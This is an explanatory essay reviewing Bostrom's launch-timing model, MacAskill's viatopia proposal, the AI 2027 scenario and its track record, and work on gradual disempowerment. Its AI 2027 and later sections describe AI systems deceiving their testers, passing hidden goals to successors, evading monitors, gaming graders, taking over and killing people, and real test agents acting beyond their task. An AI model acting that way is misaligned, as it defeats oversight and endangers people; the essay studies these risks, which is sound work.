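These waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper misprints the 31.4 as 14.3, an error that a reader found. The waits are longest when the risk is high and safety research makes progress, but slowly. In this model, the AI Futures Project's proposed delay until 2040 is about right if the risk starts at 80 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

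Bostrom also tries other assumptions. If people care 3 per cent less about each later year, the 9.4 years rise to 11.3. If life after launch is also twice as good, the figure falls to 6.7, and adding a typical aversion to risk raises it to 8.4. Even with that added caution, the launch would carry a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

The assumption of a constant death rate matters more than these adjustments. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.76 per cent of the world's population, less than a third of the model's 2.5 per cent. People have roughly 40 years left on average, but most will die towards the end of that period, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. Using the real death rate in Bostrom's formula raises the 9.4 years to about 20. That is somewhat too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages,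 but the correct figure is clearly above 9.4 years.

### When to pause

Bostrom's more elaborate model assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the system itself. In one case AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent. The risk falls by 5 per cent a year until AGI exists, then at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent for the following year, after which progress slows again. The best pause lasts 1.3 years and leaves a risk of about 20 per cent. Bostrom therefore advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He made up these rates to illustrate the pattern, so his advice depends on whether safety research does speed up soon after AGI arrives.

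It also depends on someone stopping at the right moment. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months at most, well short of 1.3 years. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might exempt the military or become permanent. A worldwide ban might need an enforcement system that drifts towards totalitarianism. He therefore says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

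The best launch date also differs between people. The old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch. Someone who thinks 70 years is a full life would wait longer. Bostrom rejects that view and cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

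### The replies

Much of the criticism concerns the people the model leaves out. Commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called indifference to future generations sociopathic. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that, for a utilitarian who counts future people, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of millions of years.

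Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a complicated ethics and wanted to see what follows from it. He added that governments come closer to this view than to its opposite, since they spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. That is a fair description of budgets, but it doesn't show that voters would be indifferent to extinction.

A small concern for posterity changes the result a great deal. One commenter reran the model with people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch drops from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent, and people can still expect about 1,000 more years of life. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had found that a risk of a few per cent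 could be a rational gamble for humanity, a much more cautious figure than Bostrom's. He also warned that selfish actors would rationally accept more risk.

Other critics objected to the two outcomes the model allows. The commenter cousin_it pointed out that AI aligned with a few powerful people could make everyone else's life worse than death. Another commenter asked what happens if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires get the treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, too little to justify accepting a large risk. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on a fair distribution of power as well as aligned AI.

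Several readers also asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine or in preserving the dead for later revival would justify a longer wait, but he thinks the medicine has advanced slowly so far and few people will choose preservation. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medicine, and he sees this as another reason to pause late.

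Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted that people would cite the paper as a vague argument for acceleration and ignore its assumptions. Bostrom conceded this was plausible. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarized the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026), under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

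## MacAskill's proposal to postpone the final choices

In Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, either everyone dies or everyone gains a very long life. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that includes two written with Fin Moorhouse, that humanity could survive, become enormously rich and still miss most of the value within its reach. He concludes that people should postpone choosing a final destination and aim first for a society that will be able to choose one well.

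### Survival and flourishing

The essays score futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future scores at least 0.9 and a mostly-great one at least 0.5. Gambles define the scores, so a future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

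MacAskill puts the chance that humanity survives this century above 80 per cent, and the value of the future if it does survive at less than 10 per cent of that of the best feasible future. If the figures are exactly 80 and 10 per cent, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08 of the best feasible. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future perfect if humanity survives, without reducing the risk of disaster, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

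| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

The first three rows use MacAskill's figures, and the last two apply the same formula to people who are more worried about survival. Someone who gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of surviving would find the two problems equally large.

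The comparison measures only how much there is to gain. Nobody knows how to make the future perfect, and MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his approach. He claims only that flourishing deserves roughly the same priority as survival, partly because self-interest already gives people a reason to avoid extinction. On his figures, even a modest increase in the value of the future, from 10 to 12.5 per cent, would do as much good as eliminating the risk of not surviving.

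### How a good world could lose most of its value

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and almost entirely as they please. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. This world could still contain an enormous moral mistake that its inhabitants never notice, even though many readers would call it close to perfect.

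Digital minds are one example. If the law treats them as software, their owners may mistreat them on a huge scale. But if they get the vote, they could soon outnumber humans and run the world, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. Wellbeing is another example. Today, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who also values knowledge and friendship will both recommend health and money. But a civilization that can design minds would have to choose between beings in permanent bliss with no friends and beings with richer but less pleasant lives, and each of these people would consider the other's choice a terrible waste.

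This argument has some historical support. Slavery and the subjugation of women often didn't look wrong at the time, even to the victims. Tens of billions of farm animals now live in misery each year, and religious conservatives, environmentalists and socialists would each name a different catastrophe in progress. These views can't all be right, though, so the number of alleged catastrophes doesn't show how many are real.

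Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to explain why one mistake could remove most of the future's value. They treat that value as the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1. Suppose a civilization scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on five of them and 0.03 on another, perhaps its treatment of digital minds. Its average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. If the 0.03 were 0.9, the product would be 0.64.

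They then treat the five factors as independent, with each score equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The best future in a thousand, which they use here as the best feasible one, has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of that.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The average future achieves about 15 per cent of the best feasible value with three factors, 6.5 per cent with five and 2 per cent with ten, and nobody knows how many factors there are. The factors may also not be independent, because a society that reasons well about one moral question will probably reason well about others. If all five factors always had the same score, about 13 per cent of futures would reach half of the best feasible value. This matters for MacAskill's proposal, which relies on a society becoming better at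 moral reasoning in general.

It is also unclear why the factors should multiply. If they added up, the civilization that mistreats digital minds would keep 78 per cent of its possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a life that goes well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain may be closer in value to an average life than to the best, which counts against adding. But few people would say such a life has only 2 per cent of the value of a healthy one, so the right method may lie somewhere between adding and multiplying. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, since a product of positive numbers can't be negative.

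### Moral views that are hard to satisfy

Besides the product model, the case rests on a claim about moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if very few futures count as mostly great under it, and "easygoing" if many do. They think most plausible views are fussy.

On some views, such as total utilitarianism, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. The part of the universe humanity could affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Achieving most of the possible value would also require putting the resources to almost exactly the best use, because the best experiences are probably far better than typical ones.

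Many people would prefer a view on which value has a ceiling, so that a good enough world can't become much better. Whether this makes the target larger depends on how the ceiling works:

- If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilizations, humanity's contribution is too small to bring the total noticeably closer to the ceiling. Value is then roughly proportional to resources again.
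- If it applies to humanity's own contribution, and the view counts good and bad things separately, tiny flaws become decisive. In a civilization spread across 10²² stars, one part in 10²² is a whole star system of bad things, enough to cancel more than half of the achievable value.
- If the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying a low ceiling, it is easygoing. But then adding one small utopia to a universe of evenly balanced joy and misery could turn it from worthless to nearly perfect, which seems absurd.

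Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge the awkward consequence that, if value is this fragile, people should hope for a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction over a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that it might still be wrong to take that gamble on other people's behalf. But anyone who wouldn't hope for it has a reason to think value is less fragile than Moorhouse and MacAskill say.

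### When people might agree

A small target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because people design them to fly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether people would aim at the best future. This could happen if most people with power came to accept the correct moral view and wanted to act on it, or if a minority did and traded with everyone else.

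Present agreement is weak evidence that most people will converge. People with different values all want health and wealth because these help with almost any goal, and the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

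Past moral progress is not much more reassuring. People today naturally approve of the changes that produced their own values. Many groups also won their rights by protesting and organizing. Chickens can't do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which would remove some moral disagreement. But people may tell their advisers to take certain beliefs for granted, much as politicians hire advisers who share their outlook. Greater wealth might make people more generous once they have bought everything they want for themselves, but so far the evidence for this is poor. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. Some future owners might also always want more galaxies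 for themselves, however many they already had.

Forethought's main argument against widespread convergence is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, they may seem so strange that people who learn them don't care, or prefer not to learn them. If no such truths exist, nothing leads people who start with different values to the same conclusion. Even two people who want to maximize pleasure would have to agree on what kind of mind has the best experiences. The argument is only as strong as the claim that a tiny range of futures would be mostly great. If that range were wide, rough agreement would be enough.

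Even people who agreed to postpone the final choices might fail to do so. Humanity could die out, competition could shape the future without anyone choosing it, or false ideas could spread because they are persuasive. An early lock-in could also take the decision away from later generations.

Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree with the idea that, if values don't converge, an ambitious person's best strategy is to gain as much power as possible. One person starts with so little power that even a hundredfold increase would barely affect the future. They think the same person could do more good in a world where values do converge, by improving its chances of surviving and flourishing.

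### Trade, and why abundance helps

Forethought finds trade more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. People who want bliss and people who want wisdom could also build a shared society whose members have both. Superintelligence might help by negotiating such deals with less effort and enforcing the contracts.

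The engineer Eric Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, had already argued that parties give up little by compromising when resources are abundant. Suppose two parties start with equal resources. If the total grows by half and one party takes 90 per cent of it, the other loses 70 per cent of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, a party left with only 10 per cent is still 200 times as rich as before. The winner also gains less from being greedy. Drexler assumes that each doubling of resources is equally valuable, and an equal share of the thousandfold total brings ten doublings, while a 90 per cent share brings only 10.8.

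Trying to take everything also risks a conflict. The table shows the minimum chance of success at which trying to take 90 per cent would be better than an equal split, assuming that an aggressor that fails keeps what it has today.

| Growth in total resources | Each doubling is equally valuable | Each extra unit is equally valuable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By half | 41% | 29% |
| Thousandfold | 92% | 56% |

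Abundance therefore strongly discourages people whose wants are mostly satisfied from attempting a grab, but it has much less effect on someone who wants each additional galaxy as much as the last. Drexler's 2024 article of the same name, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, acknowledges that people who value power over others remain a problem. The argument also requires decision-makers to see the whole thousandfold expansion as one choice. If they see a long series of small increases instead, each step may look like the top row of the table.

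Drexler therefore wanted unofficial groups to work out attractive agreements in advance. Governments would not take a thousandfold expansion seriously at first, but the agreements would be ready when AI progress forced governments to do so.

Forethought identifies several obstacles that could prevent trade from producing a good outcome. If a few people hold all the power, none of them may hold the best moral view. A majority could ban something that a minority values above everything else. Threats may be the worst problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them to extract resources from someone who does. If bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, and researchers publish little on the subject because discussing it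 might make threats more likely.

Trade is also harder between people who all want more without limit. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) suggests a partial solution. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with copies of themselves or with a flourishing civilization. Everyone values a flourishing civilization anywhere, but values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much. Acting alone, they all make copies. If they all agree to create flourishing civilizations instead, each person gets a million galaxies that they value a thousandth as much, and is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

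Each person would do even better by keeping the copies while the others paid for the civilizations, so voluntary agreements may fail. Forethought therefore tentatively favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. However, the result depends on what people want, since those who give a fixed share of their income to good causes, whatever it achieves, would not give more if the deal improved.

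These arguments changed MacAskill's mind somewhat. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he had put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised this to about 10 per cent, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent after further work.

### Viatopia

In March 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) instead describes an intermediate society, a viatopia, that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compares it to higher ground, where lost travellers can see more even if they don't yet know where to go.

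MacAskill borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that health, freedom and wealth are useful to rational people whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that a society has similar all-purpose needs: material abundance, scientific knowledge, ways to avoid war and benefit from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia should also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, make better arguments more likely to persuade people, and make decisions that give people as much as possible of what they value. These arrangements would have to be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them.

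In a footnote to the version he posted on the EA Forum, MacAskill precisely defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. A society with a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would meet this definition but fail his suggested test of very low catastrophic risk. Nobody could measure this expected value, so in practice people would have to judge a society by the list of features.

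Utopians, by contrast, design an ideal society and try to build it. MacAskill also rejects fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, because he thinks superintelligence will bring too many large problems at once. The philosopher Karl Popper called this approach "piecemeal engineering". Someone who only wants to solve the next problem has no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down so that institutions can prepare.

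Readers of the forum version of MacAskill's proposal, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), questioned both contrasts. One, who thought markets with the right taxes might be the best route to viatopia, asked when the piecemeal approach would recommend something different, since it would also aim for wealth and safety. The two approaches could plausibly differ on the ownership of distant galaxies. Nobody suffers today from the lack of rules, so the issue would never be the most urgent problem, but a bad early rule could last forever.

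Another reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill can reply that all-purpose goods are easier to identify than final goals. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to stop agreeing once they must decide what to use those goods for. People might therefore agree easily on viatopia and still have to face their hardest disagreement later.

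### Who does the reflecting

The best-known proposal for such a society is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from disaster, then take its time to debate what a good future would be. MacAskill now prefers the broader term because the reflection may not need to take centuries if AI can do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", a form of liberal pluralism, relies less on debate and more on communities trying out different ways of life.

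Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, an AI system would do much of this work and act on what people would want after such reflection. People may then receive a conclusion without having followed the reasoning, whereas in a long reflection they change their minds themselves and can object along the way. Extrapolation could be much faster and less vulnerable to propaganda, but people would find it harder to tell a surprising truth from an error.

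Forethought's doubts about convergence apply here too. Someone has to decide how the system resolves contradictions in a person's values, how much weight it gives to first intuitions, and how far it may move from the person's original values. If there are no objectively correct choices, different choices may lead to different answers. People may also reject the wishes of their idealized selves. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare explaining such wishes to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

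If they are right, people's extrapolated wishes would agree on rather little. Because Yudkowsky's system acts only where agreement is strong, it might prevent extinction, stop anyone from seizing control and leave almost everything else open. The result would look a lot like viatopia. A system with a lower threshold for agreement would do more but override more people.

### Ending the reflection

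MacAskill hopes that better arguments will win. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that people disagree about which arguments are better, that most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that AI may not help enough. Dai thinks the plan needs a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about philosophy, so convincing that everyone accepts it.

Without such a breakthrough, it is unclear who could declare the reflection finished. A majority vote could impose one group's mistake on everyone, while requiring unanimity would let a single person block any decision. If an AI system decides, people have to trust its judgement on the questions they can't settle themselves. One reader suggested never finishing, so that every answer remains provisional. This avoids stopping too early, but some choices will stay open only if people act to keep them open.

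Waiting could also make a compromise harder. People who are not yet rich might accept a good life on Earth and leave distant galaxies to those who care about them. Forethought notes that once everyone is very rich, they may be harder to satisfy because the thing they still want is more galaxies. An early agreement on how to share space might therefore be better than an open-ended debate. Bostrom's concern about deaths during a delay is easier to address, since people can develop medicine while they postpone decisions about other galaxies.

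Keeping options open requires some decisions that are hard to reverse. If whoever reaches a star system first can defend it indefinitely, preserving a choice about space means stopping everyone from settling space. That takes an authority strong enough to enforce the ban worldwide, and the same authority could make the ban permanent or break it and settle space. Digital minds pose a similar problem. Creating billions of them with full rights would be hard to undo, but banning them would prevent lives that are very valuable on some moral views.

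Besides preventing autocracy, MacAskill suggests slowing the intelligence explosion and making commitments explicitly temporary. An expiry date would help, provided the people in charge can't extend it. This suggests dividing the power to enforce the waiting period, so that no single group can both run it and decide when it ends. There may not be long to arrange this. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people could begin claiming the resources of space within years or decades if AI causes explosive industrial growth.

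## AI 2027: a race to superintelligence

MacAskill wants society to postpone choices it can't reverse. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) describes a world in which competition forces one of those choices within about two and a half years. It is the most detailed account so far of how the default trajectory could end in catastrophe. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project. He and his four co-authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next, and started over repeatedly until they had a version they found plausible. They admit that much of it is guesswork.

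### From automated research to a vote

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026, a system called Agent-1 helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without AI. In January 2027, Agent-2 raises this to three times the pace without AI. Two months later, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much programming as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms still improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because extra programming brings diminishing returns and other skills, such as choosing good experiments, are harder to automate. AI 2027 attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, so overall progress is about 2.5 times as fast (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1).

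China's leading project, DeepCent, has less compute than OpenBrain and starts about six months behind. The Chinese government merges the country's AI research into it and, in February 2027, steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. From then on, anyone at OpenBrain who wants to slow down has to explain why China wouldn't use the time to catch up.

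OpenBrain's researchers can't set Agent-3's goals directly. They train it to behave honestly and catch it lying less and less, which could mean that it has become more honest or a better liar. People need several days to check a day of its work, so Agent-2 helps to supervise it. Agent-3 also does some of its reasoning in a form that people can't read as text.

The crisis comes in the autumn of 2027 with Agent-4, which is a better AI researcher than anyone at the company. The safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and someone leaks their memo. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. If they stop, they may lose a small lead over China because of a suspicion they can't prove.

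### Two endings

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. The government and the economy come to depend on this successor. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle to its plans.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and outside experts help establish that it has been lying. OpenBrain goes back to systems that reason in readable text, and the government gives the company the computing power of its American rivals to protect the lead. OpenBrain eventually builds a superintelligence, and most people become rich, but the superintelligence obeys the committee.

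The committee's power originates long before the vote. When OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, only about 200 employees and 50 officials are supposed to know what it can do. AI 2027 predicts that Congress and the courts will be too slow, too divided and too poorly informed to intervene. Slowing down gives the committee time to make the AI obedient, but it doesn't give anyone else a say. Control of an obedient superintelligence makes the members more powerful than any institution that might restrain them. If they kept that power permanently, this ending would be a catastrophe too.

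Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy and call the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation." They wrote the race ending first, then added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises, so the slowdown ending has the same secrecy, rivalry and late start. It goes well only because researchers solve alignment in a hurry and the committee uses its position fairly kindly. In *AI 2040*, the path the team does recommend, the United States and China agree to slow down together.

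### Why tests might miss the problem

The race ending depends on a general argument that testing an AI system's behaviour can't establish its motives. Developers train a system until its behaviour looks right, but different motives can produce the same honest answers. The system might value honesty for itself, or be honest because that earns good ratings, or be honest only about things its evaluators can check. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that developers could distinguish these motives only by reading the system's internal workings, and that the available techniques aren't good enough.

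A capable system with the wrong goals would also have a reason to pass the tests, since failing would lead to retraining. Suppose developers think there is a 20 per cent chance that their system is hiding its aims. An honest system would pass a certain test 99 per cent of the time, and a careful deceptive one 95 per cent. A pass would then lower their estimate only to about 19 per cent. If the deceptive system slipped up half the time, a pass would lower it to about 11 per cent. The test is therefore least informative about the systems that are best at deception. Training against the lies that testers catch may also leave in place the ones they miss.

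Automated research leaves people less time to find the mistake. A system that designs its successor can pass on its own goals, and it works faster than people can check its work. By the time it acts openly, it may control too much for anyone to stop it.

This argument shows that good test results can't rule out hidden aims, but not that training tends to produce such aims. Amodei doubts that it usually does. The argument is also weaker if monitors can read enough of a system's reasoning to catch it planning, or if deceptive systems make obvious mistakes while still too weak to do much harm.

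### How the scenario has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that in February 2026 the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By July their preliminary estimate had risen to 75 per cent. They were grading their own work, but they rejected a more flattering method. Averaging all 15 predictions individually would have given 75 per cent in February, but seven of them were about compute.

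| What *AI 2027* predicted for 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A company worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this value by October |
| Rivals three to nine months behind the leader | Top American companies within about two months of one another |

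Most of AI 2027's descriptive predictions for 2025 were right. AI agents appeared but struggled to gain wide use, though programmers began to rely on them. AI helped less with the rest of AI research. The closer race among American companies means the pressure to hurry doesn't depend on China.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75 per cent, between the second half of 2027 and the end of 2028.

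In April 2025 the AI 2027 team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. Their timelines lengthened over the following months, then began to shorten. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated programming here means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly closer again in August.

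The largest change came in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a speedup that is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

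This revision relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, or overall progress about 1.45 times as fast if software accounts for half of it. At the bottom of METR's range, Anthropic would be behind the scenario. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The forecasters' own model had also done badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

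*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts that AI research is speeding up, but argues that an AI that is superhuman at AI research might still lack the data to master other fields. METR's findings don't address that step. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more alarmed. He thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

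### Faster pretraining

More evidence of acceleration came from OpenAI. A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for METR. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

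This jump may partly reflect how slow earlier progress was. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar loss. OpenAI's models improved greatly in between, but mainly through later stages of training. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the sevenfold increase is a poor guide to how fast progress will continue. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

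Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Progress has accelerated by this measure, but a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that AI is becoming useful, or dangerous, seven times as fast.

AI 2027 didn't anticipate that companies would publish such figures. In the story, OpenBrain tells the public less because of the danger of automated research. Pachocki released OpenAI's data so that companies could agree on common limits, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve. The METR redactions show that this openness is partial, but outsiders still get far more warning than they do in the story.

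### How current models behave

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says this matters because "alignment is not solved". Developers commonly use one model to watch another by reading its actions, written reasoning or both. If that reasoning reveals less, developers come closer to OpenBrain's position with Agent-3.

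In some ways, though, current models behave better than *AI 2027* implied. If AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario, today's systems are roughly level with Agent-3. Yet monitors can still learn much from their written reasoning, and companies use very capable programming agents every day with little serious harm so far. In their review of 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo found only one possible case of extreme misbehaviour outside tests, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting.

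Worse incidents have happened since. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task, in a small number of runs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring.

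AI 2027 also predicts mostly good behaviour at this stage. Agent-3 passes its honesty tests on well-defined technical tasks, and OpenBrain sees only problems it thinks it can patch. The record so far is a good reason to trust current models with much of their work, but a much weaker reason to trust a successor that understands its tests better than its testers do.

### Five other scenarios

Kokotajlo's team tried to predict the most likely course of events. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), instead presents five scenarios so that policymakers can check whether a policy would work in all of them. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or gradually, and in whether one dominant actor or many competitors control it. Each scenario has two endings.

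In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks, and investors lose patience. In one ending, a last huge training run disappoints, and by 2029 AI is a cheap, ordinary tool that people have had time to get used to. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, so it can't be recalled. By December 2027 a research collective has broken the model's safeguards, and criminals use the unrestricted versions for a wave of hacking.

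"Plateau" has been less accurate than *AI 2027* so far. It describes progress levelling off by late 2026, when progress actually sped up. A plateau could still come later, but the second ending shows that slower progress wouldn't be enough to make AI safe.

In CFG's "Big AI", agents become very capable but still need human oversight, and a few American companies come to dominate. One ending, "silicon blackmail", describes what could happen if those companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

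## Losing human influence without an AI takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of the future without a decisive moment like the small committee's vote in *AI 2027*. As AI systems gradually take over the work that keeps the economy, culture and the state going, these institutions depend less and less on people and slowly stop serving them. This can happen without any AI system lying, rebelling or seeking power. They argue that the loss could be permanent and might end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of the world's resources. The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*.

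### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, go to court or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't run without them. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders. Even a culture survives only if its followers are healthy and productive enough to pass it on. These needs limit how badly an institution can treat people, whatever its leaders want.

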